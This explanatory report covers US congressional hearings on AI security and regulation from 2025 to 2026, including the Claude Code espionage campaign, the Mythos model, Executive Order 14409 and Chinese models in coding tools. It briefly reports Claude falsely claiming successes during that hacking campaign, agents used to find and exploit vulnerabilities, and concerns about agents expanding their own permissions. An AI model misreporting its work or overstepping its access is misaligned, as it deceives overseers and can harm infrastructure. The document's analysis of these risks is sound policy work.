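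Villasenor's warning is a good argument against the first of those options, since the government would again hold sensitive files, but a much weaker one against auditors who never take the files away. When Hank Johnson asked whether disclosure rules could avoid trade secrets, Villasenor said that in general they could, depending on the sector. Toner's own proposals were fairly modest. She was open to a law requiring disclosure, but when Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, asked whether companies should have to take part in the government's testing and threat-sharing programmes, she said "most likely not".

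The witnesses also disagreed about how secure America's lead was. Benjamin Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called export controls on chips futile because Chinese companies kept getting around them. Toner thought access to computing power was America's biggest advantage and that the controls showed signs of great success. She said DeepSeek had trained its best-known model on chips it bought before the United States tightened its rules in 2023, and that its chief executive had named computing power as his main constraint. If she was right, the United States had some room to regulate without losing its lead.

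### The attempt to bar state AI laws

In 2025, House Republicans put a provision into the budget bill to stop states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for 10 years. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the provision in mid-May. One of its subcommittees held the hearing *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2025) a week later, too late for the testimony to influence the committee's vote. The full House passed the bill the day after the hearing.

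Supporters of the moratorium mainly argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies. In testimony that year, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, urged Congress to protect interstate commerce by imposing a "learning period moratorium" on excessive regulation. At the June hearing on China, Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked all three witnesses how the moratorium would affect the competition.

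None of them endorsed it as it stood. Mahnken wanted more details, but said the country had to keep moving forward. Beall agreed that thousands of state bills would slow companies down, but said the public wanted federal safeguards. Ideally, he said, Congress would pass those and override state laws at the same time. He said a similar mistake had caused the decline of American nuclear power, where light regulation had potentially led to an accident and the accident had led to far too much regulation. Clark also wanted a federal law and feared a similar overreaction if an accident happened without one.

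Moulton opposed the moratorium. He said Congress was only now recognizing the dangers of social media, 20 years after its invention, and could learn from what states tried. Clark, whose company would have to comply with those state laws, then told him that without a federal law the country should keep the option of acting at the state level.

On July 1, six days after the hearing, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had spoken up for songwriters at the Senate's 2023 hearings, proposed the amendment. The June testimony probably had little effect on the vote. The witnesses testified to a House committee after the House had already voted, and Blackburn had her own reason to oppose the moratorium, since Tennessee had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations.

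The idea remained in later drafts, and industry kept asking for it. To support her request for a 10-year pause, Kinsey Fabrizio of the Consumer Technology Association told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform in September that state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year. Most such bills never become law, so her figure exaggerates the number of rules a small company would have to follow.

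### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its AI coding tool, to carry out much of a hacking campaign. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, asked the chief executives of Anthropic and Google Cloud to testify (Friedman, 2025, *GOP leaders on House Homeland ask Anthropic, Google execs to testify*). For the December 17 hearing, the companies instead sent Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and Royal Hansen, a Google vice president for security. Eddy Zervigon, head of the security company Quantum XChange, and Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, also appeared. Republicans Andy Ogles of Tennessee and Josh Brecheen of Oklahoma chaired the subcommittees that held the hearing.

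The group attacked about 30 targets, including foreign governments and global companies, according to Graham's testimony in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Most of the attempts failed, but a handful succeeded and the attackers took sensitive information. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, enough for one human operator to do the job of a 10-person team. Anthropic noticed the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next 10 days it closed the accounts, warned the targets and contacted the authorities.

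Graham's written statement also described the AI's limits. People still made the important decisions, such as whether to move from scouting a target to attacking it. Claude often reported successes that had not happened, so the operators had to check its work. The campaign used only methods that security specialists already knew. At the hearing, however, Brecheen said that such attacks now needed "little to no human interaction". Coates's written testimony placed the targets "across the United States", which does not match Graham's description.

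Almost everything the subcommittees knew about the campaign came from Anthropic, which had detected it, measured it and identified the culprits. Graham said the company had high confidence that the Chinese Communist Party sponsored the group. He cited technical evidence, the choice of targets, and a pattern of activity that matched Chinese working hours, lunch breaks and national holidays. This is reasonable evidence, but the company had competing interests. The campaign embarrassed Anthropic because its safeguards had failed, but it also supported policies the company already favoured, including tighter controls on chip exports to China.

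### What Anthropic asked Congress for

Graham made three main requests. The first was rapid testing of models for capabilities that matter to national security, with a law to make permanent the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit. The second was better channels for AI companies and the government to share information about attacks. The third was industry investment in AI tools for defenders, for example to find and repair vulnerabilities. Anthropic also supported requiring the largest developers to publish how they test for and manage national security risks.

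The first two measures probably would not have prevented this campaign. CAISI was already testing Claude models before release under a voluntary agreement, and Anthropic was already sharing information with other AI companies. Graham's requests would make those arrangements more reliable and extend them to less cooperative companies. They would not make Anthropic or any other developer responsible for the damage when someone misuses its model.

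Coates's testimony suggests that defenders' more basic problem was slow repairs. He cited Verizon figures showing that organizations took a median of 32 days to repair vulnerabilities in devices at the edge of their networks. Attackers could begin exploiting known vulnerabilities on a mass scale in a median of five days. He also cited a study in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten professional security testers on a live network. A hospital that needs a month to install a repair gains little from hearing about an attack sooner unless it can also install the repair faster. Coates therefore wanted more automated defences and software that is secure from the start.

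### What members asked, and why Axios saw no remedy

Ogles first asked Graham whether the campaign was an early warning and which gaps in the country's defences needed attention. He compared AI to the nuclear arms race but said he could see no ceiling for AI. Graham said that attacks could grow in scale and that models might eventually invent new methods, then repeated his three requests. Brecheen asked how Congress could help the Department of Homeland Security. He acknowledged his own limits and said that many members felt "really unqualified" to discuss the subject. He also expected attackers to find other models even if American companies improved their safeguards, which is a serious objection to any remedy that relies on those companies alone.

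Democrats mostly criticized the Trump administration. Shri Thanedar of Michigan called it shocking that the president had agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. He also asked for a 10-year extension of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about threats and was due to expire the next month. In a written statement, Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the full committee's ranking member, said that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had lost hundreds of employees that year. James Walkinshaw of Virginia made a similar complaint about the loss of technical staff across the government. Delia Ramirez of Illinois objected to the department's use of AI to monitor immigrants and social media.

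That afternoon Axios' *Congress wakes up to AI cyber threat* (2025) concluded that members knew AI was about to push American cybersecurity "off a cliff" but not how to prevent it. Its main evidence was that members of both parties repeatedly said they were still working out how regulation of AI threats would function. Brecheen called the session "an exploratory exercise". Axios also pointed to a political obstacle. The administration wanted fast development with minimal regulation, and the members who doubted that approach did not agree on an alternative. Congress's failure to pass a federal privacy law, despite trying since 2018, was discouraging.

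The verdict is slightly harsh, because members did have proposals. Thanedar's proposal to extend the law had support outside his party, and at Toner's hearing in May a former Trump administration official had also backed renewing it. But that law was already in force when the attackers struck, and rebuilding CISA's staff would largely restore what the government had recently lost. Neither proposal addressed what was new, which was that an American company's AI model had done most of a hacker's work. Ogles told the witnesses that they had the subcommittee's attention, and suggested a working group with the industry.

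## The House hearing of June 2026: frontier models and autonomous agents

On June 4, 2026, six months after the hearing on the Claude Code espionage campaign, Andy Ogles's cybersecurity subcommittee returned to the subject, now concerned with more capable models. It discussed frontier models, AI agents and AI coding tools, and their effect on critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Only four members asked questions, according to the transcript by Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. They were Ogles, the Tennessee Republican in the chair; Delia Ramirez of Illinois, now the ranking member; Vince Fong, a California Republican; and Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat. The low turnout left time for a second round of questions.

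Most of the questions arose from two recent events. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing such models.

### Mythos and its restricted release

Mythos is a general-purpose model that proved unusually good at finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to less careful people. It therefore started Project Glasswing, which let selected organizations use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers could exploit them. Fortune (2026) listed Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the first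 participants, along with roughly 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software.

By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and fixing them had become the bottleneck, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Ogles told the hearing that the model had gone to "roughly 50 large companies", but Anthropic had announced about 150 more organizations two days earlier, on June 2, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

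Magaziner said that no earlier tool had been able to assist cyberattacks in the same way. The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the press had repeated Anthropic's account uncritically. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and complained that Anthropic would not release the details behind its figures.

The witnesses' written testimony partly supports both views. Mozilla credited Mythos with finding 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in its Firefox browser, after an earlier Anthropic model had found 22. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source library, reported only one new vulnerability. Britain's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate on a range of tasks for the amount of text it processed. Mythos was apparently a large advance on Anthropic's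 earlier models, but perhaps not far ahead of its main rival.

### The executive order of June 2

Trump had cancelled an event to sign an earlier version of the executive order on May 21. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, but some industry officials wanted 14 days. The signed version allows up to 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

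Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives most of its tasks to federal agencies. One is the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks.

| Agency | Main task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Speed up the defence of civilian federal systems; help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models "where appropriate" | 30 days |
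| Treasury, consulting the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | Form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and check vulnerabilities and organize repairs | 30 days |
| Office of Management and Budget | Look for existing grant money for applicants developing AI that detects vulnerabilities | 30 days |
| Treasury, the NSA and CISA, consulting Commerce and others | Create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for early government access | 60 days |
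| Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | None |

Developers do not have to take part. A company that does can ask whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides. If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

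The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners get the model, possibly long before the public does. The order gives agencies no power to delay a release, whatever they find. The classified test covers only hacking. Ogles warned in his opening statement that a foreign copy of an American model, stripped of its safeguards, could help someone build a biological weapon, but the order has no test for that.

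### The witnesses and their interests

Sandra Joyce, a Google vice president, runs the company's threat intelligence group, which tracks hackers. Google develops frontier models, sells security services and was one of the first Glasswing partners. The committee published the four witnesses' written statements in one file, beginning with *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), which describes at length a four-step defence system built around Google's own tools.

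Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI support. Google therefore had ties to two of the four witnesses. Meserole said he would not advocate particular policies, and the forum has a policy against lobbying. But he asked for clearer antitrust guidance so that the companies could discuss how to counter adversarial distillation without fear of breaking the law.

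Jack Cable, formerly of CISA, runs Corridor, which sells software that checks code as AI agents write it. He wanted Congress to require security safeguards for AI coding in government, which would expand his company's market. Matthew Guariglia is a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that says it gets less than 5% of its funding from corporate sponsors.

Anthropic did not testify, although it belongs to Meserole's forum. Nobody from CISA or a utility testified either, so members could not ask how CISA would carry out the order or what a small water district would do with a frontier model.

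### Forecasts, and criminals who used AI

Meserole mainly argued that the abilities of models such as Mythos "should not have come as a surprise". His written testimony cited researchers who predicted in early 2025 that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of that year, and Mythos later scored 93%. Meserole also listed vulnerabilities that AI had found in real software. In August 2024 an AI system in a government-sponsored competition found one in SQLite, a common database. In 2025 a Berkeley team found 15 zero-days with AI agents, and Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20.

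Meserole was right about the direction of progress but less convincing about its speed. The forecast is good evidence about programming ability, but SWE-bench does not measure hacking. Small differences near the top of a test can also hide a large improvement, since a model that scores 93% fails about a third as often as one that scores 80%. The discoveries are more relevant and confirm that AI had been finding real flaws for well over a year before Mythos. But a rise from one to 15 and then 20 gave little reason to expect 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within weeks. Part of that increase came from 50 organizations searching at once.

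He concluded that companies and government should strengthen their existing channels for sharing information instead of building new ones. The same trend also supports writing rules in advance, which is easier for Congress when it can predict the danger.

Joyce said Google had discovered criminals who used an AI model to help find a zero-day and write code to exploit it. They planned to attack many targets, but Google worked with the software's maker to repair the flaw first. In her written testimony, she called this the only confirmed case Google had seen and inferred that governments had been doing similar research. She was less careful when she spoke to Ogles, telling him that criminals were "creating zero days", as if Google had confirmed several cases.

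The criminals had no access to Mythos or its rivals. They used a harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps. Joyce's written testimony also describes a group with suspected links to China that aimed an agent at Asian technology firms. The agent could map a target and choose its next tool by itself.

Her evidence weakens the argument for concentrating on the newest models. The order covers only models above a threshold of hacking ability, so it would probably not have covered the model in Google's only confirmed case.

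### Should vetting be mandatory?

Magaziner thought the country was lucky that Anthropic had warned the government and major technology companies about Mythos, when it could have released the model to everyone or sold it to Vladimir Putin. He welcomed the order, noted that it was voluntary, and asked the panel whether vetting before release should be mandatory.

Only Cable replied. He was glad that the White House had chosen a voluntary approach, because he believed defenders would gain more than attackers from wide access. Magaziner then asked what would stop a developer from selling a dangerous model to the highest bidder. Cable said that open-weight models were only a couple of months behind, so attackers already had these capabilities. That is a reason to doubt that vetting would delay attackers for long, but it does not answer Magaziner's question.

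Even a short delay can be valuable. Magaziner said large financial institutions had told him they used Mythos to find thousands of vulnerabilities they had not known about, and that the damage could have been "incredible" without that head start. But Cable said software makers had fixed very few of the flaws Anthropic had reported, and thirty days would do far more for a bank with a large security team than for the volunteers who maintain an open-source library.

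Joyce did not answer Magaziner. She said twice at the hearing that AI was too important not to regulate and too important not to regulate well, but she never named a rule that Google would accept. Her written testimony proposes no law. She also praised the order, which added little to what her employer had already agreed to do. Google had agreed in May to give the government access to its models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

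Guariglia argued in his written testimony that companies must be free to release new models without the government's permission, and that limits on what they may release were neither appropriate nor necessary. Nobody asked him about this at the hearing. Ramirez had said in her opening statement that companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. She then put all her questions to Guariglia, apparently without noticing that he disagreed with her on this point. No witness supported mandatory vetting, either aloud or in writing.

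In the second round Magaziner asked which agency should do the vetting. He understood the order to give the main role to the Treasury. He had heard of draft legislation that would give that role to the Commerce Department, and said a colleague had recalled that Congress once imagined a similar role for CISA. None of the witnesses pointed out that the order divides the work. The Treasury forms the clearinghouse but designs the framework jointly with the NSA and CISA, and the NSA's director decides which models are covered.

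Meserole said the work required real expertise and praised what CAISI had built up. He came close to recommending the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, but did not do so explicitly. The order does not name CAISI and gives Commerce only a consulting role. When Magaziner followed up by asking about next steps, Cable called for large-scale software repairs. Nobody else offered a view on which agency should do the work.

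Magaziner's proposal would have needed an act of Congress. As Just Security noted, the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory system without existing statutory authority, and the order did not invoke any.

The administration began restricting models anyway. In the week after the hearing, it barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of the newer Mythos 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had become an involuntary licensing regime in practice. From the other side of politics, the Center for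 American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) later called the framework voluntary "in name only".

Neither restriction can have come from the framework, because officials did not finish it until August. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the government used export controls in Anthropic's case and later lifted them. Magaziner had worried that a developer might refuse to cooperate, but the events of June suggest a different problem: the government can hold back a model without any published standard for when it should.

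The finished framework did not supply one. The White House kept it private, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an official said unclassified documents need not go to everyone. The framework excludes open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so it does not cover those Cable had said were only a couple of months behind.

At the hearing, Guariglia warned of a "tiered regime" in which companies in good standing with the administration get the best security tools and others stay exposed. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) gives that fear some support. The companies at the White House meeting agreed to the framework, while the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. The administration had still not published the framework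 in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described it as a de facto licensing system.

### If an agent shuts off a city's water

Ramirez asked Guariglia who would be responsible if an AI agent protecting a city's water system mistook a clean computer for a hacked one, shut down access and caused the system to fail. "I don't know who's responsible under current law," he said. He added that the public might have to rely on the city to learn what had happened, because the companies would not be forthcoming. She then asked what realistic recourse a community with few resources would have, and he said he wasn't sure.

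Guariglia's answer does not prove that the law has a gap. He works on surveillance and policing, and Ramirez asked nobody else. A court would probably start with ordinary negligence and the contract between the city and its supplier. It might then have to decide whether the city, the seller of the agent or the developer of the underlying model had been careless, which could take years. The order does not cover this case, because its section on criminal law concerns people who use AI to break into computers, and this agent would be a defensive tool that malfunctioned.

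Joyce and Meserole could have said more about preventing such a failure. In written testimony, Joyce recommends agents that write, test and apply repairs "at machine speed", which removes the human bottleneck. Joyce also advises operators to confine agents to separate parts of a network and not let them expand their own permissions. Meserole explains in a statement that such limits are needed because a model's mistakes are hard to predict, but an operator can set firm rules for what an agent can access.

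A city could, for example, let an agent flag a suspicious computer but require a person to approve any shutdown. Waiting for approval would slow the response, and Joyce argued that attackers with AI leave defenders very little time. No member asked her how much speed a water system should give up for that protection, or who would pay if one of Google's agents made the mistake. Ogles kept the record open for 10 days, so members could still have sent her those questions in writing.

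### Utilities without the staff

Ogles asked how the order's help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities would work in practice. He said many of them struggle to install updates, keep track of their equipment or find staff, and that advanced tools might only bring them more alerts. Joyce suggested federal grants to provide "the know-how and the funding". Cable said that most of these organizations' weaknesses were basic and could be fixed without a frontier model, and that software makers should use such models to secure their own products. He also supported the PILLAR Act, a bill to give state and local governments resources for cybersecurity.

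Fong had discussed the problem at a round table with schools, hospitals, energy providers and water districts in his district. He told Cable that a company like Corridor could quickly turn thousands of AI findings into repairs, but a small water district might have no realistic way to keep up with the same list. Cable again recommended safer products, along with AI that detects attacks. Fong asked Joyce the same question and another about protecting AI models from manipulation. She talked about Google's work on its own model and Chinese hackers inside American infrastructure. For small operators, she offered only Google's published threat reports, which a utility needs staff to read and act on.

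Safer products would help small utilities most in the long run because these products require the least from the customer, but they do little for a utility that must keep running its old equipment in the meantime. Grants could pay for staff, but the order contains no new money, and the existing grants it directs officials to look for would go to developers of detection tools.

Guariglia's written testimony answered Ogles's question most directly, although Ogles had put it only to Joyce and Cable. Guariglia wanted the government to invest in updating software promptly, keeping accurate inventories and retiring software that nobody maintains. Joyce's written testimony also answered Fong better than her spoken reply did. AI tools can test which flaws an attacker could reach from outside the network, so a small team could start with those and leave much of the list for later. Somebody would still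 have to install and supervise the tools, and neither the witnesses nor the order settled who would do this.

### Surveillance and hoarded flaws

Guariglia was more worried about the government's own use of AI. For most of history, he said, watching everyone cost too much in employees and storage, which protected people's privacy. AI removes much of that cost. His written testimony gives the example of a model that infers someone's ties to a mosque from website visits, social media activity and the location of their phone during services.

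Guariglia wanted Congress to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect, and to change Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which was due to expire the following week. Section 702 lets the government collect digital communications without individual warrants. These include messages from Americans, which the FBI can also search without a warrant. Ogles asked whether the law protected Americans from AI, and Guariglia said it did not. He told Ramirez that FBI agents should need a warrant to check whether the Section 702 database contains a particular American's messages, and that defendants should be told when evidence against them came from it.

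These reforms would be useful whether or not the agencies used frontier models. Guariglia gave no example of an agency using a frontier model on Section 702 data, though he said secrecy hides such uses. His best evidence of the government's intentions was the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He said the Pentagon had demanded the company's technology for all purposes, including mass surveillance of Americans.

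His other objection, which had more to do with the hearing's subject, concerned the vulnerabilities that intelligence agencies sometimes keep secret so that they can use them for spying. The NSA did this with a flaw it had found and could exploit with a tool called EternalBlue, which criminals and foreign governments later used. Guariglia accepted that the government acts as both attacker and defender. But he argued that as AI makes flaws easier to find, other people will more often discover the same ones, so agencies will gain less from secrecy than they do now and quick repairs will matter more. This is a strong argument for disclosure in general, though an agency might still gain a great deal from a flaw that stays secret for a few weeks.

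The order makes the issue more urgent because it puts the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models are covered and gives the government access before other partners. It allows for conditions on how agencies use a model but does not specify them. The Treasury's clearinghouse will coordinate repairs, but the order does not require the NSA to report its own discoveries to the clearinghouse.

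No member asked about hoarding. Guariglia raised it again in his closing remarks, and Ogles invited him to send in his thoughts. The next day the majority published its own account, *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). It quotes the other three witnesses at length but omits all of Guariglia's answers and every question from Democrats, including Magaziner's about mandatory vetting and Ramirez's about the water supply.

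## The House hearing of June 2026: AI coding tools and Chinese models

The June 4 hearing also covered AI-written software and the Chinese models inside some AI coding tools. Ogles said in his opening statement that AI was writing software faster than people could review it, and he worried about coding tools that rely on foreign models Americans cannot fully vet (House Homeland Security Committee, *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

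Jack Cable of Corridor gave most of the evidence on AI-written code. At CISA, he had helped build the Secure by Design initiative, which urged software makers to remove whole classes of flaws before selling a product. He had testified to the full committee as Corridor's chief executive in May 2025 (House Homeland Security Committee, *Innovation Nation*, 2025). Corridor sells security software for AI coding, so it stands to gain customers if people think AI-written code is dangerous.

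### Cable's figures and their sources

Cable argued that attackers still rely on old kinds of flaws. Even Mythos, he said, was finding buffer overflows, which date from 1972. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and an attacker may be able to use the excess to take control. But the quantity of code has grown. An engineer can now start an agent from a phone and have a large piece of new code by the end of lunch, and some companies have begun to release code that no person has reviewed.

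Two of the six main figures in Cable's written testimony are Corridor's own. The other four come from a post on X, a Semafor article, the academic benchmark BaxBench and Anthropic's count of the flaws it had reported.

| Figure | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 14 times more code committed on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, in 2026 than in 2025 | Post on X | 2026 was only five months old, and people wrote some of the code |
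| AI generates 75% of Google's new code | Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in Semafor | It is the company's own count |
| About a third of the best models' code has problems | BaxBench | Includes code that is faulty but not insecure |
| 13% of agents' code changes contain vulnerabilities | Corridor's internal data | Cable gave no sample size or measure of severity |
| Security guidance cuts vulnerabilities by 60% | Corridor's customers | Cable described no comparison group |
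| Software makers had fixed 6% of more than 1,500 flaws found with Mythos | Anthropic, as of May 22, 2026 | Apparently leaves out many repairs to Firefox |

Cable overstated the benchmark result at the hearing when he said that the best models introduce vulnerabilities roughly a third of the time. His written testimony refers to "security or correctness issues", which include programs that do not work. A broken program that its developer throws away is no use to an attacker, so the share of dangerous code is probably lower than a third.

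The 6% figure makes the situation look worse than it was. Six percent of 1,500 is 90, but according to the same testimony, Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws that Mythos had found, so Anthropic's count must leave out most of those repairs. Anthropic had also announced Mythos only in April, so many software makers had probably had just weeks to respond, but the backlog was still large.

Cable's claim that agents write more secure code per line than people do was the most favourable to AI, but he cited no source for it. If he was right, the danger comes from the volume of code. An agent that made half as many mistakes per line as a person but wrote 14 times as much code would still make seven times as many mistakes.

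Corridor's two figures are the hardest to check, and Corridor profits if customers believe them. Its customers are also unusual because they chose to buy security software. They may be more careful than other companies, or they may have come to Corridor because they had a problem. Cable cited academic research, including BaxBench, which found that security instructions help agents write safer code. That finding supports the direction of the 60% claim but not its size. No member asked him about any of these figures.

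### How many flawed changes would remain

A simple calculation shows what Cable's figures would mean together. It starts with 1,000 code changes made by agents.

| Situation | Changes | Share with a vulnerability | Flawed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 13% | 130 |
| 14 times the volume | 14,000 | 13% | 1,820 |
| 14 times the volume, with a 60% cut | 14,000 | 5.2% | 728 |
| Needed to return to 130 | 14,000 | 0.93% | 130 |

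Guidance would prevent 1,092 flawed changes, but the number left would still be 5.6 times the original 130. To get back to 130, guidance would have to prevent about 93% of the flawed changes.

The calculation applies Corridor's 13% to every agent and assumes that agents' changes grow as fast as all the code on GitHub. It treats a 60% cut in vulnerabilities as a 60% cut in flawed changes, although one change can contain several vulnerabilities. It also assumes that Corridor measured the 13% before giving agents any guidance. If some agents already had guidance, the calculation counts part of the benefit twice. Many changes never reach a product that anyone uses, so the danger might grow more slowly than the number of flaws.

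Cable told the subcommittee that properly guided AI coding offered a more secure future. By his own figures, guidance alone would not achieve this if the volume of code grew that fast. He also proposed using AI to rewrite old software in memory-safe languages, which automatically prevent mistakes such as buffer overflows. He said that projects which once took years and cost millions of dollars now took weeks and cost thousands. He praised TRACTOR, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to translate unsafe code, but named no project completed at the lower cost.

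He also asked Congress to let federal agencies and their contractors use AI coding tools, provided the tools have guardrails that block whole classes of flaws. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the security of AI-written code might become an issue in government contracts. Contracts are a sensible place to start, because the government can set conditions on what it buys without regulating every programmer. But a contractor could meet a rule that only required guardrails and still deliver far more flawed code than before, so the rule would also have to set a standard for the finished software.

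### Should companies check a model's origin?

In the second round, Ogles asked whether companies should treat a model's provenance (its origin and history) as they treat that of other software. He also asked what they should find out before letting a Chinese model into the systems where their programmers work. All four witnesses replied, according to Hendrix, but none suggested anything to check.

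Joyce said that regulation was important and that threats to the supply chain were growing. She then changed the subject to criminals who write exploits with older models. Her written testimony was more helpful. In it, she recommended transparency about a model's lineage, its training data and the software around it. She also described a criminal group that said it had compromised popular GitHub repositories, which could expose the keys that companies use to access AI services. A company using only American models could suffer the same attack, so buyers need to know more than a model's country of origin.

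Meserole wanted to address the problem earlier, by stopping foreign developers from distilling American models. Cable said companies used Chinese models because those models performed best, and that the answer was to build competitive American open-weight models with safeguards.

Guariglia said people should judge American and Chinese models the same way, since without better privacy and surveillance laws both could threaten civil liberties. That is a fair point about personal data, but Ogles had asked about coding tools. A company can keep its data from a model's developer by running the model on its own computers, though this does not make the code the model writes any safer.

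### The joint investigation

In April 2026, Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the full House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, opened a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They first wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to the Homeland Security Committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026). The investigation later included the food delivery company DoorDash.

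The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on November 20. They had received documents and briefings from the three companies, received classified briefings, and held private round tables with agencies, industry and academics. *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China's announcement, says the committees also examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

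Airbnb used customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One assistant handled about 80,000 interactions a day, and another model summarized about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb ran the models through service providers in the United States. DoorDash said it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on computing, a low threshold for a large company.

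Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. A business could therefore have bought an American coding tool without knowing that it relied on a Chinese model.

The report attributes the popularity of these models to their low cost, customizability and near-frontier performance. An open-weight model good enough for customer support can save a great deal of money at 80,000 interactions a day. Cable gave a similar explanation but emphasized performance at the hearing. His written testimony adds that companies can run open-weight models themselves and train them further for particular tasks. The report supports his complaint about the lack of an American competitor. In a recent independent ranking, the best American open-weight model came tenth,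 behind six Chinese ones.

Bot Mutiny also reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the preceding year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a developer who downloads a model may test it for an afternoon or use it for years.

### How far the Huawei comparison holds

In their foreword, the chairmen compare Chinese AI models to the cheap telecommunications equipment that American carriers bought from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairmen argue that models could be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and pass it on in other products.

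DoorDash's evidence weakens the comparison. The company said that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. Unlike replacing equipment on towers, switching models requires no physical work. Anysphere's case suggests that tracing the models is harder than replacing them.

The report is more persuasive about risks that a company cannot see. According to Bot Mutiny, the report cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This is the report's most direct evidence that a model's origin can affect the code it writes. A security test that never mentioned those subjects would miss the fault.

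These findings suggest that the witnesses could have told Ogles that a company should ask its supplier which base model a tool uses, where that model runs and how quickly the supplier could replace it. The company should then test the code that the tool writes, including with unusual requests. It should do the same with an American tool, because it cannot tell from a supplier's nationality whether the code is secure.

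The committees made 12 recommendations, which Smalley (2026) describes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. In two of them, the committees answer yes to Ogles's question by recommending a standard for establishing where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components in a product. They also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, and they call for an American open-weight initiative and systematic testing of Chinese models.

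Those restrictions would not stop attackers from using the same models. The foreword describes breaches at several South Korean financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. A ban on the model in American offices would not prevent a similar attack on an American bank. Chinese models can also help defenders. International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that one had helped to contain a cyber incident involving OpenAI in July.

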